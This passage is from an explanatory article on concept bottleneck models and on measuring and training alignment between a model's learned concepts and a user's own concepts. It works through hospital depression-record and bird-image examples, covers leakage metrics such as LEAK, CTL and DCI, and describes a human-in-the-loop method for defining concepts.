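# Aligning a model's learned concepts with a user's own concepts as a training objective

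## Background: models that predict through named concepts

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that first describes an input using concepts and then computes its prediction from that description. The concepts are properties a person can name, such as "anxiety" in a patient or "striped chest" in a bird. This design is meant to let people follow the prediction and correct it. Whether it does depends especially on whether the value labelled "anxiety" tracks what the person reading it means by anxiety. Some methods make this match part of the training objective, so the model is trained both to predict well and to apply each concept roughly as a particular person would.

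Medical records are a good example because the raw data are so different from the way a clinician thinks. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) uses the records of 9,802 patients with depression from a Boston-area hospital. Each record counts how often each of 989 codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures appears in the patient's past. The task is to predict whether a doctor will prescribe an atypical antipsychotic (a newer type of antipsychotic) within a year of the patient's first antidepressant. A model could attach a weight to each of the 989 codes, but a clinician reasons about conditions. The codes for generalized anxiety and the sedative lorazepam matter to a clinician because they suggest that the patient has anxiety.

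The patient's row of counts is x, the list of concept values is c, and the outcome is y. The concept definition, g, maps x to c. The prediction function, f, maps c to a prediction of y. The whole model predicts y as f(g(x)).

In a very simple version, g is a list of codes for each concept, and a concept is 1 if any of its codes appears in the record and 0 otherwise. The function f can be a logistic regression, which adds up the weights of the concepts that are present, adds a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. Suppose "anxiety" has a weight of 1.2, "insomnia" has a weight of 0.4, and the constant is −0.9. A patient whose record shows insomnia but no anxiety gets a sum of −0.5, which gives a probability of about 38%.

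### The concept bottleneck model

The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named and studied systematically in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Researchers had built such models to recognise faces and animals in 2009, but neural networks trained directly from input to output soon became more accurate. The 2020 paper revived the approach. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers more than a hundred works, fifty of them from 2025.

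"Bottleneck" means that the input may influence the prediction only through the concept values. Two similar designs break this rule. One predicts the concepts and the outcome side by side from the same input, so changing a concept value doesn't change the predicted outcome. The other gives f the raw input as well as the concepts. Changing a concept then changes the prediction, but f may still infer the same condition from the raw codes. A strict bottleneck assumes that once c is known, x holds no further information about y, as Knab and colleagues state formally. If something outside the list of concepts also affects prescribing, a strict bottleneck loses that information.

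Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary neural network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match the annotated value of its concept. Their knee x-ray model predicts a grade of arthritis from ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and their bird photograph model predicts one of 200 species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

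Training needs examples that come with all three items: an input x, concept labels c and an outcome y. Let L_C be the error on the concepts and L_Y the error on the outcome. There are three standard ways to fit the two functions:

- **Independent training** fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y). Here f learns from the annotated concepts, although in use it receives the output of g, mistakes included.
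- **Sequential training** fits g in the same way, then fits f on the output of g, by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y). This lets f adjust to the errors that g tends to make.
- **Joint training** fits both at once, by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c). The weight λ sets how much an error on the concepts counts against an error on the outcome.

As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary network. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit.

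The choice of training method affects what the concepts end up meaning. Independent and sequential training fit g without using the outcome, so predicting the outcome can't shift "anxiety" away from its labels. In joint training, a change in what "anxiety" responds to reduces the total loss whenever it lowers L_Y by more than λ times the amount it adds to L_C. Such a change is usually possible. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) points out that many concepts are yes-or-no, but the unit for each is a continuous number, and the extra precision can hold information about the outcome that does not belong to the concept. Researchers call this leakage.

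### Correcting a concept by hand

In an intervention, the user overrides some of the values in g(x), and f computes a new prediction from the edited list without any retraining. If the clinician knows that the patient in the example is anxious, although no code on the list records it, she can change "anxiety" from 0 to 1 and run f again. The sum then rises from −0.5 to 0.7, and the probability from about 38% to about 67%.

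In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether an email was fraudulent, or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. A simple interface displayed the model's prediction and six concepts, in blue if the model had detected them and in grey if not. One group could change the concepts and see the prediction update.

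Correcting a concept can involve more than setting it to yes or no. In the bird classifier of Koh and colleagues, the jointly and sequentially trained versions of f take unbounded scores, so the researchers convert a user's "yes" to the 95th percentile of that concept's scores in the training data and a "no" to the 5th percentile. They also change related attributes together, since a person who looks at a wing reports its colour once and does not answer separate questions about red, black and brown.

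*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for intervening on a concept. A user may replace a wrong value with the true one to get a better prediction, or set the concept to a fixed value regardless of the truth to learn how much the prediction depends on it. Neither operation shows what would happen if someone changed the patient. Setting "anxiety" to 0 shows how the model's output responds, but not how successfully treating the anxiety would affect the doctor's prescribing.

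### Three kinds of learned concept

So far, "anxiety" has been a name attached to one of the model's internal values. That value can relate to the name in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse because the model looks the same from outside in each case.

In the weakest case, the value only helps prediction. Koh and colleagues trained such a model as a control. Its middle layer is the same size as the concept layer, but its training ignores the concept labels and minimises only the error on the outcome. Each unit in that layer responds to whatever mixture of features helps predict the outcome. Someone could inspect the units afterwards and name them. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) describes a branch of the field that works roughly like this. Its methods first search the data for recurring patterns, by criteria other than predictive use alone, and the patterns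 are named later. A name added at that stage may describe the unit fairly, but it did not influence what the unit learned.

A concept can also match public labels, which are annotations stored with a dataset for anyone to use. Standard training schemes aim for this match, and papers often call such labels the "ground truth". According to Koh and colleagues, though, each original bird annotation came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and one worker might record a belly as red while another recorded it as "rufous", a reddish brown. To reduce the noise, the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. The resulting label describes the species and may not match a particular photograph. Bogani and colleagues mention a bird photographed from behind that is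 still labeled as having a striped breast. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly may therefore not have learned the concept that a person looking at the picture has in mind.

Expert labels also reflect the judgment of particular people. In the x-ray data, a single radiologist judged most of the clinical findings. Where no human labels exist, some developers now get them from a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe this as passing on the larger system's concepts, possibly with its defects.

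The third possibility is that the concept matches the user's internal concept, which is what this particular user means by the name. This meaning shows in how the user would apply the name to cases, including awkward ones. One clinician may count a lorazepam prescription as a sign of anxiety, while another, who prescribes the drug for sleep, may not. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) argues that interpretability is subjective for this reason. A word like "intraepithelial" helps explain something to a doctor but not to most patients, and annotations can use a familiar name in a sense the user does not share. From here on, concept alignment means the degree to which a learned concept has the meaning that the user gives to the concept of the same name.

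Lage and Doshi-Velez consider whether the code "other insomnia" in the hospital data should count towards "anxiety". Counting it might well improve the forecast of psychiatric outcomes, so a concept chosen only for prediction would include it. A published definition of anxiety might include it or leave it out, depending on who wrote the definition and why. A clinician who regards sleeplessness and anxiety as separate conditions would leave it out. The predictive concept, the published definition and the clinician's own concept agree in many cases, but alignment is worth training for because they sometimes differ.

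### Why the user's meaning matters

The practical argument for the third kind is that it gives a person less to read. Lage and Doshi-Velez base their method on the claim that if g produces concepts close to the user's own, the user can interpret the whole model by inspecting f alone. In the example, the clinician already knows what "anxiety" and "insomnia" stand for, so she can read one weight for each instead of a table of 989 codes.

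If the match fails, the same reading misleads her. Suppose training has placed "other insomnia" inside the definition of "anxiety". She sees the weight of 1.2 and concludes that anxious patients are much more likely to receive an antipsychotic. But the weight describes a mixed group, some of whom have insomnia but not anxiety. She can't detect this from the model's accuracy, since the extra code may have improved it.

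Corrections go wrong in the same way. For a calm patient who cannot sleep, she would see "anxiety" at 1 and reasonably change it to 0. Her edit lowers the probability from 67% to 38%, and part of what it removes is evidence about sleep that g had wrongly counted as anxiety. She corrected the concept according to her own meaning, but f was fitted to a different one. Koh and colleagues point out that the validity of interventions depends on how well the predicted concepts align with the true ones. When a user intervenes, the "true" concepts have to be the concepts as she understands them.

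Barbiero and colleagues offer a more formal version, in which a model is interpretable to a user if two routes from input to answer agree. In the first, the model computes an answer, which is then translated into the user's terms. In the second, the model's inputs are translated first, and the user does the reasoning. But the routes may agree only under a translation that the user doesn't know to apply. In one of their examples, a model sorts digits into even and odd using two concepts with Latin names, "nulla" for zero and "unum" for one. When shown a zero, the model switches "unum" on and "nulla" off, and correctly answers "even". The two routes agree if the translation swaps the names back. A reader of Latin who takes the names at face value would still get the model's reasoning backwards, and she couldn't discover the mistake from the model's correct answers.

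Reading f alone is enough only if the user has some reason to believe that g matches her own concepts. Lage and Doshi-Velez require g to be readable as well, so that a clinician needs to look through the list of codes behind each concept only once. In the image models of Koh and colleagues, g is a deep network with no such list, so the user can only compare the concept values with her own judgement on particular cases.

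### Two accuracies and three routes into training

Papers in this area often report two measurements. Downstream accuracy, which many papers call task accuracy or label accuracy, is how often the final prediction is right. Concept accuracy is how often a learned concept's value matches a reference label for that concept, usually averaged over all the concepts in the model. For graded quantities such as arthritis severity, researchers report the size of the error instead. Concept accuracy measures agreement with whoever supplied the reference labels, such as the crowdworkers who labelled the bird attributes, so it is evidence about a user's meaning only if the labels express that user's judgement.

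Training can align a model's concepts with a user's in three ways. The first is to make alignment a constraint. Lage and Doshi-Velez maximise downstream accuracy subject to an intuitiveness constraint, under which a concept definition may contain only associations that the user accepts, so "other insomnia" stays out of "anxiety" however much it would improve accuracy. The second is to add a weighted alignment term to the loss, as in joint training, but base that term on the user's judgements. The model's concepts can then depart somewhat from the user's meaning if prediction improves enough, and the weight determines how much improvement is enough. The third is to use the user's own labels as the target. The user marks which patients have anxiety, and a classifier g learns to reproduce those marks. The outcome y is not used to train g, and f has to predict y from the concepts that g produces.

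## What counts as a match and how it is measured

All three routes need a test of whether a learned concept means what the user means by it. Comparing the model's labels with the user's is not enough, because two concepts can agree on every labelled case and still respond to different things. If every patient in a sample who has insomnia also has anxiety, the sample can't show whether the model's "anxiety" concept also responds to insomnia. Marconato and colleagues therefore define a match by how the learned concept responds when something changes.

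### Two observers of the same input

The framework starts with the factors that cause an input, such as the shape, colour and position of an object in a photograph. A model computes a list of unnamed values from the photograph, and a person describes the same photograph using her own named concepts.

A user's concepts can differ a lot from the true causes of an image. Someone who is colour-blind can't tell apart certain wavelengths that helped to cause the image. Most people judge an apple's ripeness by its redness, without understanding the biology that makes it look ripe. A model that recovered the true causes perfectly might be of little use to such users.

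An earlier version of the theory, *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022), did not separate the user's concepts from the causes that generate the data. It assumed that some of these causes are already meaningful to the user, and measured alignment against them because the user's own concepts are generally unobserved. This assumption is reasonable for the position of an object or the colour of someone's hair. It is harder to defend for "anxiety", because the processes behind a patient's record may not include a factor that coincides with one clinician's idea of the condition.

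### Turning one knob at a time

Suppose a user has a knob for each of her concepts, and turning the "size" knob changes only the size of the object in the picture. If one of the model's values changes only when she turns this knob, she can call that value "size". Marconato and colleagues call this name transfer. The model's concepts are aligned with hers if the names keep their meaning when she transfers them to the model's values.

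To state this formally, write h_1, …, h_n for the user's concepts and m_j for one of the model's values. Alignment requires that

m_j = μ_j(h_π(j), N_j)

Here π(j) picks out the one user concept that m_j follows, μ_j is the function that turns that concept into the model's value, and N_j is random noise. The definition adds two conditions:

- **Disentanglement:** as long as h_π(j) stays fixed, m_j doesn't respond, even if someone forcibly changes all the other factors.
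- **Monotonicity:** as h_π(j) increases, the average value of m_j either always rises or always falls.

The clinician from the hospital example can test this on a single record without looking at any outcomes. She adds the code "other insomnia" and changes nothing else. As she understands anxiety, the patient is no more anxious than before. If the model's "anxiety" goes from 0 to 1, the concept fails the disentanglement condition.

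The definition allows the model to list the concepts in a different order or use different units. The model may also hold two versions of one concept, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because the user can trace both back to it. The concepts don't have to be statistically independent, because the definition concerns what happens when one changes and the other does not. For example, anxiety and insomnia often occur together, so the model's values for them should often rise together too.

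### Why disentanglement is not enough

Researchers have often treated disentanglement as a way to make models interpretable. Marconato and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the first condition above, which does not require monotonicity.

Suppose a user grades anxiety from 0 to 4, and the model assigns those five grades the values 3, 0, 4, 1 and 2. The value depends only on anxiety, so it is perfectly disentangled. But as the user raises the grade one step at a time, the value jumps up and down, and she can't predict the next one. A sufficiently flexible f could learn to unscramble the values, and the final predictions would then be just as accurate. Disentanglement also allows two different grades to have the same value, in which case nobody could tell from the value which grade was meant.

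Monotonicity matters mostly for graded concepts like this one. A yes-or-no concept has only two values, so any function whose average output differs between them is monotonic. The hospital concepts are yes-or-no, so whether they match depends almost entirely on the disentanglement condition.

Most uses don't require perfect alignment. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model that sorts apples by ripeness needs an aligned "red" but not an aligned "blue", since blue never appears in its explanations. People also communicate well enough with words whose meanings they don't fully share. Even a perfectly aligned explanation can fail if the reader is inattentive or has too much to read.

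### When the user's concepts depend on one another

Turning one knob often moves others, contrary to what the knob test assumes. For example, someone who knows about metal expects its colour to change as it heats up, and that expectation is part of what she means by temperature.

Marconato and colleagues handle such cases by comparing groups of concepts, which they call blocks. In a simpler example, a user describes an object's position as left–right and up–down, while the model stores a distance and an angle. Each of the model's values depends on both of hers, so a one-to-one comparison fails. If she treats position as a single block, she can still follow what the model does. Block-wise alignment requires each block of the model's values to depend on only one block of hers. The function relating the two blocks must also be reversible and simple enough for her to anticipate.

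This criterion depends heavily on what "simple" means. Putting "nose shape" and "sky colour" in one block would meet the mathematical requirements if the function were reversible, but few people could keep track of the result. How much mixing a person can follow is a psychological question, which the framework leaves to user studies.

Block-wise alignment also covers concepts with causal links between them. If someone heats the metal, its colour changes in the photograph, and the model's "colour" changes with it. But if the user edits the concept list instead, setting "temperature" to high, "colour" doesn't change, because the model contains no link from one to the other. She wouldn't expect this result, even though both concepts are named correctly. Likewise, a clinician who believes that anxiety causes insomnia might expect switching off "anxiety" to change "insomnia", but in a standard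 bottleneck it doesn't.

To rule this out, Marconato and colleagues add a requirement from the study of causal abstraction. A change to the user's concepts must lead to the same result whether its effects are traced through those concepts and then mapped to the model's, or the change is mapped first and its effects are traced through the model's concepts. To meet this requirement, one must know the causal links among the user's concepts and among the model's. The 2023 paper found no existing metric suited to concepts with such links.

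### Inferring a concept map from a user's labels

In practice, users seldom have knobs. They can look at cases and say whether a concept applies. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, define alignment in a way that fits this situation. They treat it as Bayesian inference about the parameters θ of the concept map, which plays the role of g. Given inputs x and concept labels c, the result is a probability for every possible setting of θ:

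p(θ | x, c) = p(c | x, θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(c | x, θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

The prior p(θ) is how plausible each version of the concept was before anyone supplied labels. The likelihood p(c | x, θ) is how well that version accounts for the labels. The integral adds up the product of the two over all versions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

In a simple example, one version of "anxiety" counts a lorazepam prescription as a sign of anxiety and another does not. Each has a prior probability of 50%, and the clinician's labels depart from her own definition 10% of the time. If she labels a patient who takes lorazepam but has no anxiety diagnosis "not anxious", the probability of the version without lorazepam rises to 90%. A second such label raises it to about 99%. Labeling patients who have both the prescription and the diagnosis, even a thousand of them, would not change the probabilities,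 because both versions predict the same label for them.

This definition is better than the knobs because it needs only labels and keeps a record of what remains uncertain. It is weaker because it concerns only how well the map reproduces c and does not restrict what else the map's numerical output may contain. The paper calls the labels "ground-truth concepts", but they must be the user's own for the inferred concept to be hers.

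Those labels have to determine which things the concept applies to. Barbiero and colleagues (2025) describe a concept as a description paired with the full set of objects that satisfy it. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to the same objects. A finite number of labels covers only part of a concept's full set of objects, and the model's version of the concept may differ from the user's on the rest.

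### Leakage

To define leakage precisely, Marconato and colleagues use dSprites, a set of images that each show a white shape on a black background. A developer trains a model to output the shape and its size, with complete labels for both, on images where the shape is always in the centre. The developer then freezes this part of the model and sets a new task, which is to tell whether a shape lies closer to the top right corner or the bottom left. A classifier that receives only the values for shape and size does better than chance, even though the answer depends only on position, because information about position has leaked into those values.

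The paper defines the amount of leakage, Λ, as the advantage that the concepts give to the best possible predictor:

Λ = max over q of E[log q(y | m)] − max over r of E[log r(y)]

The predictor q receives the concept values m, and r receives no input. If the two corners are equally common and q predicts the correct one 70% of the time, with 70% confidence, Λ is about 0.12 bits out of a possible 1. Position must vary independently of shape and size in the test images. Otherwise, if squares appeared mostly at the top right, even a flawless "shape" concept would predict the corner.

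Marconato and colleagues prove that Λ is zero if the concepts are aligned. They also conclude that Λ can be zero only if the concepts hold no information about position, but this does not follow, because the data-processing inequality they rely on runs in the opposite direction. For example, if positions were spread evenly and "size" varied slightly with how far the shape lay towards the top left or the bottom right, that would not help in choosing between the top-right and bottom-left corners. Λ would then be zero even though the concept depended on position. A leakage test therefore detects only information that helps with the task the tester chose.

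Labelling more examples doesn't necessarily help. *GlanceNets* (Marconato and colleagues) describes an experiment in which researchers trained concepts for the handwritten digits 4 and 5, then used those two concepts to sort all the other digits into even and odd with accuracy well above chance. The paper's explanation is that the model had never encountered the other digits, but they look related to a 4 or a 5. The more closely a concept captures the look of a 4, the more its value on a different digit can reveal about that digit.

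### Concept accuracy and AUC

Most papers still report only concept accuracy and downstream accuracy, as Alshami and colleagues found in November 2026.

Concept accuracy has a well-known problem with rare concepts. If 2% of patients have a condition, a model that always answers "no" is 98% accurate. One remedy is to correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Debole and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. For a single concept it is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half:

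AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

The model that always answers "no" gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Debole and colleagues average the AUC over all the concepts in a model. Some of their averages are as low as 0.17, far below the 0.5 that random scores would give, so it is safer to use these figures to compare models than to read them as probabilities.

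AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which is its main weakness as a measure of meaning. Suppose a model gives anxious patients a score of 0.9 if they go on to receive an antipsychotic and 0.7 if they don't, and gives patients without anxiety 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Every anxious patient ranks above every patient without anxiety, so the AUC is 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, concept accuracy is 100%, and the clinician would find no wrong labels. But f can still predict the outcome exactly from the score.

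### Putting a number on leakage

The LEAK score of Debole and colleagues compares the learned concepts with the labelled ones as predictors of the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Sort the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the outcome, weakest first.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts and train two linear classifiers to predict the outcome. One receives the true labels, and the other receives the model's values.
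3. Subtract the F1 score of the classifier on true labels from that of the classifier on the model's values. (F1 combines how many positive predictions are right with how many real positives the classifier finds.) Call the difference gap_ℓ.
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, and average the gaps, counting negative ones as zero.

The formula is

LEAK = (1 / (k·Z)) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers on true labels. Dividing by Z makes the highest possible score 1. Suppose there are three concepts, and the true labels give F1 scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as the list grows. The model's values give 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The gaps are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.13. Z is 0.5, so LEAK is about 0.27.

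Concepts with little bearing on the outcome should predict it badly. The task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, is to predict a person's labelled gender from 39 other attributes. The learned concepts predicted gender better than the true attribute labels did, even when the classifiers received all 39, so the extra information must have come from outside the list. Debole and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a picture in which the name of a basketball team becomes part of the concept "young".

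LEAK can reveal problems that AUC can't. On Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes, a standard concept bottleneck model had an average AUC of 0.99 and a LEAK score of 0.18. But poor concepts can also score low on LEAK, because concepts that hold little information have little to leak. On the bird photographs, a model called LaBo had a LEAK score of 0.01 and an average AUC of 0.25. A concept that has lost some of its proper information and gained improper information can also score low if it predicts the outcome about as well as the true label does. And because the classifiers are linear, they can miss information that the concepts encode nonlinearly.

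A newer measure works on one concept at a time and doesn't depend on a linear classifier. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the formula for concept-task leakage, or CTL:

CTL_i = max(0, (I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y))

I(ĉ_i; y) is the mutual information between the model's value and the outcome y, or how much knowing the value reduces uncertainty about y. I(c_i; y) is the same quantity for the true label, and H(y) is the initial uncertainty about y. In the example with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the model's value removes all the uncertainty. If anxiety were unrelated to prescribing, CTL would be 1, the worst possible score, even though the AUC would be perfect. A related measure, inter-concept leakage, compares how much information two learned concepts share with how much their true labels share.

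These scores are also easy to misread, because a low score does not always indicate success. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the outcome from the image, not from its concepts.

A more direct check is to give f the true value of every concept and measure downstream accuracy again, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does. If f relies on what the concepts mean, accuracy should stay the same or improve. It rose for three of the four designs tested and fell sharply for the fourth, LF-CBM. A user who corrected every concept in that model would have made its predictions less accurate.

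### Measuring disentanglement

DCI is a common measure of whether each learned concept responds to one thing. Debole and colleagues train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the true concepts from the learned ones. The forest yields a relevance R_ij for each pair, showing how much learned concept i helps to predict true concept j. Dividing each relevance by the total for concept i gives shares P_ij that add up to 1. The disentanglement of concept i is then

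D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij

where k is the number of concepts. The sum is never positive, and it gets further from zero as the shares spread out. A concept that is relevant to only one true concept scores 1, and a concept that is equally relevant to all of them scores 0.

Suppose there are three concepts, and the learned "anxiety" has relevances of 0.8 for anxiety, 0.1 for insomnia and 0.1 for pain. In base 3, log 0.8 is about −0.203 and log 0.1 is about −2.096. The sum is 0.8 × (−0.203) + 2 × 0.1 × (−2.096), or about −0.58, so D is about 0.42, a low score for a concept that is mostly right. If the relevances were 0.5, 0.5 and 0, a much worse mixture for the clinician, D would be 0.37.

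D also depends on the number of concepts, because that number is the base of the logarithm. With the 112 attributes of the bird data, the same shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would give a D of about 0.86. Scores from datasets with different numbers of concepts are therefore not directly comparable.

D_i also ignores which true concept has the largest share. A value that tracks insomnia perfectly but is named "anxiety" gets a perfect score. So does the scrambled scale of 3, 0, 4, 1 and 2, because a random forest can unscramble it. DCI can only detect mixing with labelled concepts. If nobody had labelled position in dSprites, position could leak into "size" without affecting the score.

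Correlations in the data also complicate measurement. If bald men are more likely to have beards, a good "bald" detector will help somewhat to predict "beard". The oracle impurity score, which Debole and colleagues also report, accounts for this by measuring how well the true concepts predict one another and counting only the learned concepts' departures from that pattern.

To include monotonicity, the *GlanceNets* paper by Marconato and colleagues replaces the forest with a linear regression. If a straight-line formula can recover each true concept from its own learned value, the relationship is both disentangled and monotonic. But this test is too strict in another way, because a straight line fits some monotonic relationships badly, such as a severity score that rises quickly and then levels off. In 2023, the same three researchers recommended measuring the two conditions separately. To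 test disentanglement, the tester forces changes to single factors. For monotonicity, the tester changes one factor by different amounts and uses a rank correlation to check whether larger changes to it produce larger changes in the model's values.

Forced changes are easy to make in computer-generated images, where the tester controls every factor, but harder to make in photographs. Alshami and colleagues include a test called SUB, which uses synthetic bird images with one attribute substituted for another. It scores whether the model detects the new attribute and whether it stops detecting the old one. Another of their tests measures how much of the evidence for a concept falls within the image region an annotator marked for it. The models they tested did consistently badly on this second test, including those with high concept accuracy.

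### InterVenchA and human perception

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterVenchA, a benchmark that tests alignment through interventions. It compares two neural networks that process the same images. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on each network's internal activity. The autoencoder rewrites that activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, and it can convert the features back into activity. These features serve as the concepts.

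The benchmark separates two properties. Translation means that the features of network A, passed through B's decoder, reproduce B's activity. Concept consistency means that a feature in A and the feature with the same number in B stand for the same thing. To test consistency, the researchers might find the features that A needs in order to recognise certain classes of object, delete the features with those numbers in B, and check whether B loses those classes and keeps the others. The translation score M_tr averages five such measures, the consistency score M_cont averages three, and the overall alignment score is

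M_align = (M_tr + M_cont) / 2

In theory, translation and consistency imply each other under certain assumptions, but in the experiments on vision models they didn't. Training for translation gave an M_tr of 0.73 but an M_cont of only 0.22, while training for consistency gave an M_tr of 0.14 and an M_cont of 0.60. So two systems can convert each other's information quite well even when their individual concepts don't correspond, and a user who reads concepts by name depends on that correspondence.

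The researchers then checked their measure against human perception. Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives, completed 2,063 trials. In each trial, the participant looked at the images that most strongly activated one feature in one network, then chose which of two other sets of images was more similar to them. One set came from the corresponding feature in a second network, and the other came from a random feature in that second network.

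| Features shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| From autoencoders trained without alignment | 51.7% |
| From aligned training, with poor transfer between networks | 58.6% |
| From aligned training, with good transfer between networks | 66.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The odds of a correct choice were about 1.5 times as high for features with good transfer as for those with poor transfer (95% interval 1.24 to 1.81). The measure therefore tracks something people can perceive. But participants chose wrongly in a third of the trials with the best features, and results varied far more between features than between people. The trials also tested only one part of the score, whether a simple classifier built on one network's features still works on the other's.

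Both systems in InterVenchA are neural networks. The participants judged whether two sets of pictures looked alike, but never said what they would mean by a concept. Two networks could agree perfectly on a concept of "anxiety" that a particular clinician rejects.

### What one person has to supply

AUC, LEAK, CTL and DCI have the same limitation as concept accuracy, because in nearly every published result the "true" concepts are labels that came with the dataset. Alshami and colleagues say their measures for models trained on concept labels assess alignment with annotated concepts. The formulas would work just as well with one person's labels in place of c, but those labels are hard to get.

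LEAK and DCI need a label for every concept on every case. For the 112 attributes and roughly 5,800 test images in the bird data of Debole and colleagues, one person would have to make about 650,000 judgements, not counting any for training images. AUC needs fewer labels because she can label one concept on a modest sample, if the sample has enough cases with and without the concept.

The choice of cases matters as much as the number. A random sample of patients will contain many on whom all reasonable definitions of anxiety agree. To find out whether the model's concept matches hers, the clinician has to judge patients on whom the definitions disagree, such as one who takes lorazepam but has no diagnosis. To test disentanglement, she has to judge whether the concept changes between paired cases that differ in one respect. To test monotonicity, she has to grade or rank cases, since yes-or-no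 labels contain no information about order. If the developer uses any of her judgements for training, the match has to be measured on separate ones.

To reduce the labelling a user has to do, Marconato and colleagues suggest training the model first on generic labels from crowdworkers, online sources or language models. These labels can't guarantee alignment with a specific person, so they would then adjust the model with a small number of labels from the user. Another option is to ask the user only about the concepts that seem least aligned, but they considered it an open question how to identify those concepts without already having the user's labels.

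The number of labelled examples needed also depends on how the model's values initially relate to the user's concepts. In an idealised case with ten independent yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues calculate that matching the concepts to values that mix them together could take up to 2^10, or 1,024, labelled examples. If the values are already aligned and only the names are missing, the number grows in proportion to the number of concepts, because changing each value once is enough to find the concept it matches.

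## Alignment as a constraint: definitions the user accepts feature by feature

Lage and Doshi-Velez avoid most of this labelling by asking the user about codes instead of patients. A code such as lorazepam appears in many records, so one decision about it can change the concept's value for hundreds of patients.

### The objective

The method looks for the two functions that solve

maximise over f and g: accuracy(f(g(x)), y)

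subject to: f is interpretable, g is interpretable, and g is intuitive

The researchers meet the first two conditions by choosing simple forms for f and g. The third requires the concepts in g to correspond closely to ones the user already has. The data can't show whether they do, so the algorithm has to query the user. In practice, g counts as intuitive if the user accepts every feature-concept pairing in it.

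A table A of zeros and ones holds these pairings, with a row for each feature and a column for each concept. If A_ij is 1, feature i is on the list for concept j. As in the simple version of g from the hospital example, one listed feature is enough to make the concept present:

c_j = 1 if Σ_i A_ij x_i ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

The prediction function is again a logistic regression, ŷ = σ(Wᵀc + b), where W holds the concept weights, b is the constant, and σ converts the sum to a probability.

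The list format comes from medical research, where people often define a condition by hand as a threshold on a sum of counts. Some definitions are more elaborate. *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, an earlier workshop paper on the same method, cites a rule for type 2 diabetes that requires both a diagnosis code and a prescription for a non-insulin diabetes drug. A list on which any one code is enough can't require both, and it can't express exceptions, such as counting lorazepam as a sign of anxiety unless the patient takes it for seizures. This limits how close g can get to a clinician's concept, whichever features she accepts.

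### The loop

Training alternates between the user and the algorithm:

1. The user seeds each concept with exactly one feature, such as "generalized anxiety" for anxiety. The algorithm fits f to these one-item concepts.
2. For the current concept, the algorithm proposes a feature that it has not yet considered.
3. The user accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, the feature joins the list and the algorithm refits f. If she rejects it, the list stays as it was.
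4. The algorithm records the answer and makes another proposal. After a fixed number of proposals, it moves on to the next concept.

Lage and Doshi-Velez expect clinicians to find the seeds easily. The hard part of writing a definition by hand is remembering the many less obvious codes, such as those for various sedatives. The algorithm makes several proposals for one concept before moving to another, so the user doesn't have to keep switching.

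The seeds also supply the first rejections. If the clinician seeds "insomnia" with the code "other insomnia", the algorithm rejects that code for "anxiety" without asking her. A code that the algorithm proposes later can belong to two concepts, but a seed can't. The researchers assume that people choose seeds that fit one concept cleanly.

### Choosing the next proposal

A proposal wastes the user's time if she rejects it, or if she accepts it and the prediction barely improves. The algorithm therefore gives each candidate two scores.

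To compute the predictiveness score, the algorithm temporarily adds the code to the list, leaves f unchanged, and measures downstream accuracy. This affects only patients who have this code and no other code on the list. With the weights used earlier, switching on "anxiety" raises a patient's sum from below zero to above zero, with or without insomnia, so the prediction changes from "no" to "yes".

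Suppose that 200 of 5,000 patients take lorazepam and have no listed sign of anxiety. If 125 of them went on to receive an antipsychotic and 75 did not, the trial corrects 125 predictions and spoils 75. Accuracy rises by one percentage point. (These numbers are invented.)

Testing every candidate this way took about two seconds per proposal on a dataset of restaurant reviews with 1,228 words as features. Speed matters for this kind of tool. *Labeled Anchors and a Scalable, Transparent, and Interactive Classifier* (Lund, Cowley and colleagues, 2018) describes an exploratory study in which participants failed at their tasks when each update took around ten seconds.

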